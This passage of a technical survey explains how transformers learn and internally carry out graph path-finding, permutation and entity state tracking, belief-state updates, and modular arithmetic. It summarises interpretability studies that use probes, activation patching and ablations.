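With standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model, both trained from scratch, failed too. To check for copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the networks a randomly chosen neighbour of the start node as the first node. On star graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed the chosen node's arm to its end at least 95.9 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

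Lack of depth cannot be the cause, because 36 layers are enough to trace 19 steps even at one step per layer. The errors do not build up along the path either, since the networks remained accurate on long arms when given the correct first node.

One remedy was to reverse the target, so that the model outputs the path from the goal to the start and copying gives the right answer at every step. The other was to replace the earlier nodes of the answer with identical dummy tokens, which leaves nothing to copy from. Training with dummy tokens worked for GPT-2 Large on most of the stars, but the 12-layer transformer learned only the smallest one and Mamba learned none. When Bachmann and Nagarajan followed GPT-2 Large's progress on one type of star, its predictions became accurate first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that it had learned to work backwards. If so, it must work out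 the whole path internally before it outputs the first node.

Training on the first node alone doesn't help (see the "first node only" column), so the failure isn't caused by learning to copy interfering with learning the first node. Copying uses up the training signal from the other nodes, and the signal from the first node is too hard to learn from. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that tracing four steps takes four correct operations, and that the loss improves only when all four are right. With ten candidate operations for each step, there would be 10,000 combinations for four steps and 10^19 for 19. They concede that the search would be much shorter if a network tried the same operation at every step.

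### Following an arm is the hard part

Some of the difficulty comes from how the task presents the graph. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) calculates that nine nodes named from 100 possible numbers give over 10^18 combinations of graph and goal. A network therefore practically never sees the same graph with two different goals, and it can fit the training data through accidental correlations between node names.

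The task is also harder for a standard language model because it can only pass information forwards. In a shuffled list, the connection 2 → 9 may come before or after 6 → 2, and the model needs a different rule for each order. Frydenlund trained a transformer in which every position could draw on every other. With extra layers, and with each graph appearing more than once with different goals, it learned the task in at least 10 of 11 runs for every number of arms from two to five.

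Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found several ways to teach the task to ordinary forward-only transformers. Randomly hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes was enough, as was training the network to rank all the remaining nodes in order. Training on arms that split into branches also worked, even though the test used plain stars. Varying the length of the arms or sometimes choosing a goal partway along an arm worked too.

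Frydenlund argues that these changes all give the network easier versions of the same problem. If the goal in the example is 2 instead of 9, the first node is only one step back from the goal. A network that has learned to go back one step can build on that to go back two. Varying the lengths or goals leaves the copying trick available, so a network can learn the task even when it can still copy.

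Another experiment casts doubt on whether the star tests planning at all. Before giving the path, the network had to write out the first and last node of every arm, in sorted order. It learned to identify the first nodes and the last nodes, but usually not which belonged together, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching them only requires following connections, not choosing an arm. This supports Frydenlund's view that the hard part is reconstructing the arm, not planning. It also weakens Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture, which they did not test, that standard training causes similar failures in more complex tasks such as story-writing. But none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and it remains unexplained why the easier problems are necessary.

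### Data that require looking ahead

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used more varied graphs. The connections in these graphs run one way and never form a loop, and the network has to output only the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, which depends on the wrong branches as well as the right one. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, a network can rule out the wrong branches by looking two steps ahead.

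They compared three kinds of training data:

- Naive data consisted of random graphs. The lookahead was usually only 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occurred.
- Star data resembled Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, but with varying numbers and lengths of arms.
- Balanced data contained every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally often.

To make a balanced graph with a lookahead of 12, for example, the generator first builds a chain of 12 steps from the start to the goal, then adds wrong branches of 12 or 13 steps. This graph would still reveal the answer in other ways, since the start would be the only node that nothing leads to. The generator therefore adds a chain of random length leading into the start, and more nodes with random connections.

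For each kind of data, Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The network trained on naive data was unreliable at larger lookaheads, including some, such as 5, that it had occasionally seen in training. The one trained on star data did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. Only the network trained on balanced data was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

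This network was trained to predict only the next node, as GPT-2 Large was in Bachmann and Nagarajan's "first node only" experiment. The training data for this network included easy problems with a lookahead of 1 or 2, and in a later paper Frydenlund attributes its success to this kind of variety. But it was also trained on over 4,000 times as many examples, and all its positions could attend to one another, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most.

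A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing beyond that.

### Merging paths

To explain these results, Saparov and colleagues propose that the network uses path-merging. Each node's vector holds the set of nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer extends that set by merging it with the set of a node at its edge. Take a chain of nine nodes from A to I:

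| Stage | Nodes that A's set contains, besides A | Where the new ones come from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connections only | B | the input |
| After one merge | B, C | B's set |
| After two merges | B to E | C's set |
| After three merges | B to I | E's set |

The other nodes do the same in parallel, so when A's set reaches E, E's set already covers the next four nodes. To choose the next step, the network must find a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal. A node's set can also hold the nodes from which it can be reached.

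Path-merging is closely related to the doubling method that Merrill and Sabharwal used to prove that logarithmic depth is enough for graph connectivity, but here the network learned path-merging during training. It is debatable whether this counts as search, since the network never generates a candidate route and then evaluates it.

To test the idea, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the network's computation on 2,000 examples. They changed attention weights one at a time to find those that affected the answer, then changed parts of the input to find what information each of those weights depended on. An example counted as explained if every node on the path reached the final position through an unbroken series of merges. This was true of almost all examples in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

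The result is good evidence that the networks merge paths, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else, because the analysis discarded attention operations that were neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may also use other methods or heuristics.

The merges were also often smaller than they could have been. Suppose A's set extends four steps, to E. Merging it with a set that covers the next four steps would extend it to eight steps, while merging it with one that covers only the next step would extend it to five. Both merges are correct, and training does not penalize the smaller one if the network has more layers than it needs.

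This probably explains why training on lookaheads up to 12 carried over only to 13 and 14. Starting from direct connections, three full doublings reach 8 steps and four reach 16, so the parallel method would also handle 15 and 16 if the network always made the largest merge. The trained network instead learned a combination of merges that was enough for 12 steps and slightly more.

### Larger graphs

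Training became less reliable as the graphs grew. For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks on balanced data, each from a different random starting point. After 236 million examples, almost none of the networks trained on the largest graphs had reached 99.5 percent training accuracy. Eight layers should be enough in principle, since seven doublings cover 128 steps.

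On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached a partial solution sooner, but network size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed for a full solution. Forward-only transformers with the position codes common in current language models behaved similarly. Saparov and colleagues suggest that easier problems early in training, or looped transformers, might help. They do not rule out an improvement at sizes much larger than those they tested, and planning in large language models is a separate question.

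Writing out the search removed the need for more layers, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. In one version, the network performed a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then backs up to try another. Given the nodes visited so far, it predicted the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every size tested. Bigger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall. A second version, in which the network alternately chose a visited node and one of its unvisited neighbours, was also harder to learn on larger graphs.

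In theory, even a one-layer transformer can find paths in trees if it writes out the steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a construction for both directions, from the goal to the root and from the root to the goal.

### Climbing back from the goal

In a tree, only one connection leads into each node, so a network can trace the path back from the goal without choosing between connections. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer, forward-only transformer to output the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf, a node with nothing below it. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the correct path for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

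This was standard next-token training, which failed on the star. It probably worked on these trees because any node along the path may have two children, so copying the next connection often leaves two candidates. The later nodes in each path therefore train the network to choose between candidates, often when the goal is only a few steps away.

The first layer combines the two ends of each connection and copies the goal to the final position. Each later layer can then find the connection that leads to the current node and move up to that node's parent, so six layers can climb at most five steps. Brinkmann and colleagues call this method backward chaining.

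The researchers tested this explanation by exchanging activations between trees. If the attention head in layer 4 only supplies the node three steps above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well after these exchanges as before. On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers behaved differently.

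The network handles longer paths partly by climbing from several nodes at once. It stores the resulting pieces of path at positions whose original content it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the final position. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect on five-step paths, and a substantial effect on longer ones. So the network uses the stored pieces, though they do not fully determine its answer.

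The network also uses a rule of thumb in difficult cases, preferring a child that is not a leaf. If the goal is still far away, a child that is a leaf must be a dead end. The last two layers implement this rule by adjusting scores. Each connection raises the score of the node it comes from and lowers the score of the node it leads to, so the scores of leaves fall and the effects on other nodes roughly cancel. The network ignores connections that start at the current node, so that node's children are not penalized, and those with children of their own score higher than those that are leaves.

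One small network thus combines a step-by-step method, a parallel method and a heuristic. It climbs one step per layer when it has enough layers, and otherwise relies on the other two. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on shuffled lists of connections but analysed it only on lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, so the details of how it works may differ for lists in other orders.

### Measuring distance instead of tracing a route

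A network can also find short paths without following connections one after another. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find such paths on graphs of 3 to 10 nodes whose connections run in both directions. Models with two layers reached 99.42 percent accuracy on new graphs, but models with one layer could not learn the task.

The first layer appears to give each connection a position in an abstract space, such that connections close together in the graph are close together in the space. These positions correlate with a standard mathematical construction. It starts from a table A, with a 1 for every two connections that share a node and a 0 elsewhere, and a table D, which lists on its diagonal how many neighbours each connection has. From these it forms the matrix

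D^(−1/2) (D − A) D^(−1/2)

The coordinates are the eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. For a simple chain, the first coordinate rises from one end to the other, so the difference between two connections' values shows roughly how far apart they are.

In the second layer, some attention heads focus on connections at the current node and others on connections at the goal. The network can then choose the connection at the current node that is closest to the goal, move along it and repeat the procedure for the next token. Cohen and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that works this way, and it found the shortest path in 99.32 percent of cases. The network's score is similar, but this does not prove that it uses the same method, since two different methods can both be right that often. The order of learning also suggests that the network compares distances instead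 of counting steps. It first learned paths with a single connection, and then its accuracy on all longer paths improved together.

The method is approximate. Most of the network's failures occurred when other routes were only slightly longer than the shortest one.

### Maps stored in the weights

In all the experiments so far, each example came with its own graph. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, instead trained transformers on many paths through one fixed graph, which the network had to store in its weights. They found that a network can do this with two tables:

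score of next node = M(current node, next node) + V(goal, next node)

M records which nodes are directly connected, and V records which nodes lie on the way to each goal. One layer is enough to add an entry from M to an entry from V. In experiments on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, extra layers helped only slightly, and performance depended mostly on whether the vectors were large enough for the number of nodes.

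The second table lacks connections that can only be found by joining separate training paths. Suppose the training paths include A → B → C, A → X and C → D → E, but no path through B ends at E. Asked for a route from A to E, the network has learned the steps from A to B and X, but has no record of either on the way to E. A person would join the first path to the third. Wang and colleagues proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer, training raises the entries in V only for combinations that appear in the data. Filling in the missing entries would increase the training loss, which is lowest when predictions match the observed frequencies. In most cases, full transformers with up to six layers also did much worse on routes that required joining separate training paths. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the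 same two-table analysis to models trained to predict several tokens at once.

A network that gives good directions on a familiar map may therefore be recalling memorized routes, which can be tested with a route that no training path covers. But if the graph has a regular layout, a network can sometimes learn connections that were absent from its training data. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers on pairs of nodes from a fixed graph, labeled by whether a path leads from the first node to the second, and then tested them on other pairs.

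The networks did well on grids with few dimensions. In a two-dimensional grid where every connection leads right or up, one node can reach another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. A node at (3, 5) can reach (7, 6) but not (2, 9). A network that learns the coordinates can answer by comparing them, without tracing a path. Grids with more dimensions and graphs made of many separate chains were harder. Larger networks did better on grids but showed no comparable improvement on chains.

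Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to the lack of a convenient low-dimensional layout for separate chains. But such a layout exists under their own definition of a grid. For ten chains of ten nodes, with chains and nodes numbered from 0, node j of chain c can have the coordinates (10c + j, −10c + j). Both coordinates increase along a chain, while between nodes in different chains one increases and the other decreases, so comparing coordinates gives the right answer for every pair. The difficulty must therefore lie in finding the layout through training. Larger graphs with the same number of chains were easier to learn, perhaps because longer chains give the network more evidence of which nodes belong together.

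## Inside models that track permutations

In theory, a transformer could track permutations (rearrangements of objects) in a few different ways. Li and colleagues worked out what trace each method should leave inside a network, then looked for those traces in trained models. Some models appeared to use an associative scan. The others first computed whether the overall permutation was odd or even, then used a scan to determine the rest of it.

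### Four methods and their traces

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for S3 and for S5, and kept a tenth of them for analysis. An instruction could be any rearrangement of the objects, not only a swap. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to output the correct state after every instruction. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained to predict ordinary text.

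They considered four methods:

- The sequential method applies one instruction per layer.
- The parallel method finds every state within a fixed number of layers by counting. It works for S3 but probably not for S5.
- The associative method is the scan from the proofs, in which each layer doubles the length of the combined stretches.
- The parity-associative method first counts the odd instructions, meaning those that take an odd number of swaps. This gives the parity of every state within a few layers. A scan then supplies whatever else the network needs to identify the state.

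To tell these apart, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer and used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They took two sequences that differed only in their first instruction and so ended in different states. They ran the model on the second sequence, but in one layer they replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the first sequence. If the model then gave the first sequence's answer, the information about the first instruction was still in those positions; otherwise, it had already moved to later ones.

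| Method | What probes can read after layer l | Prefix that restores the answer at layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the first l states | must reach position l |
| Parallel | every state, after a fixed number of layers | very short at first, then none |
| Associative | about the first 2^l states | must reach about position 2^l |
| Parity-associative | every parity after a few layers, and about the first 2^l states | as for associative, but in later layers the restored answer can have the wrong parity |

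Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. But a 12-layer model could compute only 12 of the 100 states that way, so this is not evidence that training avoids the sequential method when a model has enough layers to use it.

### One sequence, two methods

Suppose the three cups start in the order ABC. The instructions, in order, are L (swap the left and middle cups), R (swap the middle and right cups), a left turn (move the leftmost cup to the right end) and R again. An "outer swap" means swapping the left and right cups.

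| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | L | R | left turn | R |
| Correct order | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
| Combined after layer 1 | L | left turn | outer swap | L |
| Combined after layer 2 | L | left turn | right turn | outer swap |
| Odd instructions so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the associative method, position 1 holds the correct state from the start, position 2 after one layer, and positions 3 and 4 after two. A probe would therefore find the correct state at one position before the first layer, at two after one layer, and at four after two.

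The parity-associative method starts with the bottom row. Three of the instructions up to step 4 are odd, so the final order is odd, which leaves BAC, ACB and CBA. At this point, a probe for the exact state could at best assign each a probability of one third. The scan then only has to determine the position of one cup, such as C. The first two instructions move C from the right to the middle. The last two together are equivalent to L, which moves the middle cup to the left. C is on the left in both CAB and CBA, but only CBA is odd, so the final order is CBA.

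### Two groups of models

Probing and patching sorted the models into the same two groups. In both groups, the number of states that probes could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, probes could also read parity from early layers. In such a model trained on S3, the state probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third after about the second layer, as in the example.

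The attention patterns also fit the distinction between parity-associative and associative models. In one parity-associative model for S3, a head in an early layer gave significantly more attention to odd instructions than to even ones at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the associative models did so at more than 6 percent of lengths. Attention in those models instead formed a rough tree, with later layers connecting positions further apart. The tree had redundant and crossing branches, which Li and colleagues attribute to several overlapping trees.

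In the parity-associative models for S3, the activations for the six orders formed a triangular prism. One direction separated odd orders from even ones, and the other two together divided the orders into three pairs, each with one odd and one even order. The pairs differed between models. One possible pairing groups orders by the position of a single cup, as in the example.

No model showed the traces of the fully parallel method. This is more informative than the absence of the sequential method, because S3 has a fixed-depth solution that needs only a few layers. The parity-associative models learned the first half of that solution, computing the parity at every position. They could then have found the rest with a second count, but they used a scan.

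Both groups were accurate up to about the training length and then got worse abruptly. The associative models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the parity-associative models, parity stayed correct at lengths where the exact state was already wrong, so the second stage was the weak part. Li and colleagues describe that stage as brittle and perhaps partly memorized.

### What decides between them

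The groups separate early in training, and clearly enough that Li and colleagues could classify models after 10,000 training steps. Parity-associative models learn the parity of the states over all 100 steps before they learn the states themselves. Associative models learn both together, and their loss tends to fall faster and end lower.

Architecture and starting weights had the most influence on which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had been pretrained, and the parity-associative method if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Changing only the order of the training data could also change which method a model learned.

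Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned by training it on another task first. Training on parity alone made models parity-associative, including text-trained Pythia models that would normally have become associative. This makes sense because a network that already computes parity only has to learn the rest. It is harder to explain why a different task pushed models towards the associative method. The researchers generated sequences of S3 symbols from four "topics", each favouring certain symbols, and trained models to predict the next symbol. This task doesn't require composing rearrangements, yet models trained from scratch on it always became associative. Predicting completely random symbols had no effect.

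Models that start training on short sequences can still learn either algorithm. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 instructions, then 25, 50 and 100. All five reached perfect accuracy at length 25. The two that learned the associative algorithm were also accurate at length 50 before training on it, but the three that learned the parity-associative algorithm were not.

### What probes and patching can establish

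A method must leave these traces, but other methods can leave similar ones, so a mismatch is stronger evidence against a method than a match is for it. For instance, a network that combined three stretches at a time would also show exponential growth, only steeper. Prefix patching follows the first instruction's influence through the network, but it does not show what the network computes at each point.

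A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent. In some associative models, linear probes could not recover parity from any layer, although they could recover the full state from the last. The state determines the parity, so the last layer must have contained parity in a form that a linear probe cannot separate.

Experts can also interpret the same circuit differently. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) describes networks trained to multiply two elements of a group, which one team explained by the matrices that represent the group and another by the way the group divides into classes. Both these teams and Li and colleagues already knew the algorithms they were looking for. A method that nobody had thought of could go unnoticed if its traces resembled those of a familiar one.

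### Networks that learn only the first stage

Some networks learn to track only something like parity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 random rearrangements. After a short stretch of exact answers, the networks usually still identified the correct class of possible states but guessed evenly among the states in it. The table covers positions 17 to 100.

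| Task | States | Classes | Right state, given the right class (%) | Even guessing within the class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects (S3) | 6 | 2 | 33.32–33.39 | 33.33 |
| Four objects, even rearrangements | 12 | 3 | 25.00–25.02 | 25.00 |
| Four objects, all rearrangements | 24 | 2 | 8.30–8.36 | 8.33 |
| Five objects (S5) | 120 | 2 | 1.65–1.66 | 1.67 |

When there are two classes, they are the odd and even states. The even rearrangements of four objects must be classified differently. Four objects can form two pairs in three ways, and each even rearrangement either leaves these three pairings unchanged or rotates them. A network can add up the rotations in any order.

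Zhang and Li proved that these classes are exactly what a network can always recover from how many times each input occurs, without knowing the order. For the even rearrangements of five objects, the counts determine nothing, and the networks did no better than chance beyond the first few steps. Shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the networks' predictions. These results are good evidence that the networks rely on counts.

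Longer training helped little. After five million updates, a network tracking all rearrangements of four objects was reliable for only the first nine steps. Its four layers could cover 16 steps by the pairing method, so the depth limit does not explain the errors from step 10 to step 16.

Recurrent networks went through different stages. On the even rearrangements of five objects, six LSTMs and GRUs (a similar recurrent design) first learned to track the places of two objects and guessed among the three states still possible. All six later became nearly perfect, although one then lost the ability. While the networks were tracking only two objects, Zhang and Li replaced the values along the few directions in the running summary that held the two places with values from another sequence. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0 to 99.9 percent of predictions matched the places of the other sequence's two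 objects, correctly updated by the new inputs. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the network used the inserted state in its later computation.

It makes sense that the transformers did not show this stage. A network can follow two objects step by step using only their present places and the next instruction. But to combine two stretches of instructions, it needs the second stretch's effect on every place, since the first could have put the objects anywhere. Zhang and Li prove that partial summaries of stretches can be combined only if they sort the states into classes of a special kind, which includes odd and even but not the places of two objects. In their survey, every partial solution in a standard transformer was of this kind. They treat this as an observation, not a law, and a transformer with added recurrence was an exception.

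### Stories about boxes

Li and colleagues gave their models the correct state after every instruction, which ordinary text rarely does. When *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turned the task into transcripts of Python sessions, transformers needed frequent printouts of the state to learn it. Models trained on ordinary text may therefore track changes differently.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in CodeLlama-13B and other pretrained models. Its stories describe the contents of seven boxes, then put objects in, take them out or move them, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, probes could tell whether an object from the story was in the box named in that sentence about 90 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Probes for where each object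 was, regardless of which box the sentence named, stayed below 30 percent. Earlier layers also did not show the box's earlier contents, which they would if the model applied the changes one after another. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel once they know which box matters. They suspect their results differ from Li and colleagues' because the stories name each object as it moves.

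The models handled removal with a crude rule. The word for a removed object carries a kind of tag that makes the model less likely to name that object for any box. Tang and colleagues predicted that this rule would fail if a story puts a hat in Box 3 and then says to remove the hat from Box 0, where there is none. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the object in 84 percent of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 percent. Erasing the tag restored the object to the answer in 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 percent of Llama's.

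The tag also shows why probes are not enough. Probes could read it at both the object's name and the box number, and somewhat better at the box number. But erasing the tag at the box number did not bring the removed object back, while erasing it at the object's name did.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar delay when a story swaps the contents of two boxes. When the question comes, the models they tested redirect a pointer from one box to the other and fetch the object from where the story first mentioned it. They do not seem to rewrite the contents after the swap. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89 percent accuracy, compared with 34 percent for random sets of the same size. Each story had only a few boxes and one or two swaps, so the experiment does not show how well the method would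 work for a long series of swaps. The circuit may also omit backup components.

Patching is more convincing when a hypothesis predicts an answer that neither input would produce. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one pair of stories, the correct answers were coffee and tea. The researchers copied the final token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story. In late layers, this changed the answer to tea, but in layers 34 to 52 the answer became beer, the other drink in the coffee story. The activations in those layers must have carried a pointer such as "the first drink mentioned", because copying a finished answer would have produced tea.

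### Tracking probabilities

Sometimes the input does not fully determine the state. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states and emits symbols. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to track the probability of each hidden state. Together, these probabilities are called the belief state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that the activations of small transformers trained on such symbols represent belief states in the geometric pattern that theory predicts.

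An exact update is sequential, because the effect of each symbol depends on the belief so far. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that one-layer transformers use a parallel approximation instead:

estimate = p + Σ_s (p_s − p)

Here p is the belief before any symbols, and p_s is the belief about the current hidden state given only the symbol at position s. Attention adds up the corrections from each symbol in one step, and the feed-forward block then adjusts the result towards the exact belief state. Unlike the scan and parity counting, this method first treats each symbol as if the others were absent.

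The theory also predicts the attention weights. In the three-state process studied, a symbol's influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15, a symbol four places back has about 9 percent of its original influence. If x is above one third, the factor is negative and the influence changes sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so in this case one head should fail and two should succeed, which is what happened.

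*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for belief states in six open language models. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, none of which the language models had been trained on. In the best layer for each combination of language model and hidden Markov model, linear probes explained 83 to 99 percent of the variation in the belief state. Replacing the corresponding part of the activations with an unrelated belief made predictions much worse, while inserting the correct belief left them about as good as before.

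These interventions show that the models use something close to the belief state, but not how they compute it. The models' predictions alone would not have shown that they use it, because for most of the processes Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a simple rule that looks only at the last three to five letters.

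## Inside models that do arithmetic

Researchers have described the internal workings of transformers in more detail for arithmetic than for any other task. Small networks trained only on modular addition often learn a compact, parallel method that works for every pair of numbers. Large language models seem to use a looser collection of rules, although researchers disagree about how much this differs from the compact method.

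### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or 1 o'clock. A network has no direct way to add angles, but it can store each number as a cosine and a sine and combine them with two school identities, where w is the angle per unit:

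cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 10 and 3, the stored (cosine, sine) pairs are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The angle-addition identities combine these into (0.87, 0.5), the position of 1 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer c to a + b by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

With 113 numbers, one circle barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the answers next to it on the circle, which score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answers one above and below it score about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the correct one and score about 2.6, because they score high on three of the circles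 but low on the one with steps of 52.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward block with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3 percent.

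The network first memorized the training pairs, within about 1,400 passes through the data, but did not answer new pairs correctly until about 10,000. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. The rotation circuit formed gradually between these two points, while the network still relied partly on memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, because the rotation circuit needs smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never made the jump.

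### The clock and the pizza

Some networks that arrange numbers in a circle add them by a method other than rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method the Clock and describes a second method, the Pizza, in networks trained on addition modulo 59.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 both give 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies toward 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies toward 8 o'clock, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8 o'clock, and every other total has its own line through the centre. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint.

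The midpoint doesn't identify the sum when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is that of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near opposites cause almost as much trouble. The network therefore uses several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. A Pizza network was right for 32.8 percent of pairs with only one circle left in place, and for 91.4 percent with three.

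The Clock has to multiply the two inputs together, which attention can do because it multiplies content by weights that also depend on content. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a feed-forward block can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention pattern a network could use. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock, probably because extra width helps the feed-forward block more than it helps attention.

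*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the correct answer belongs to every group.

Both methods are shortcuts that handle all pairs in the same way, without a bundle of heuristics, and the computations on the circles run in parallel. But training usually doesn't produce clean circles. By Zhong and colleagues' strict test, 34 percent of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Other networks placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody had worked out how these networks add.

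A method can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a less orderly algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if the numbers are first put in a different order. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

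| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so we can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents 2 and 3. This gives 3⁵, which equals 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network does the same thing, so it multiplies by adding on a circle.

### Many small rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues, whose example of 226 − 68 appeared in the first section, studied the four basic operations in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used only numbers that each model reads and writes as a single token, which for the Llama models means numbers up to 1,000.

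Activation patching between pairs of problems, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", identified the parts of the model used for arithmetic. In Llama-3-8B, very few attention heads mattered. Three of them served all four operations, copying the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position. Six heads in total were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20. A probe could read the answer only at the final position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of these later layers were enough for nearly full performance.

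Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and sorted the patterns into types:

- Range rules respond when one of the numbers or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Remainder rules respond to a particular remainder, for example when the first number is even.
- Digit rules respond to a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
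- Some neurons respond when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such neurons can raise the score of 0.
- In division, some neurons raise the scores of two to four unrelated results.

A few such rules can single out an answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 meet the first two conditions, and of these only 158 meets the third. The real model uses many more neurons.

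In Llama-3-8B, the classification covered 91 percent of the important neurons, though the match did not have to be close. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule applied to 60 percent of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly.

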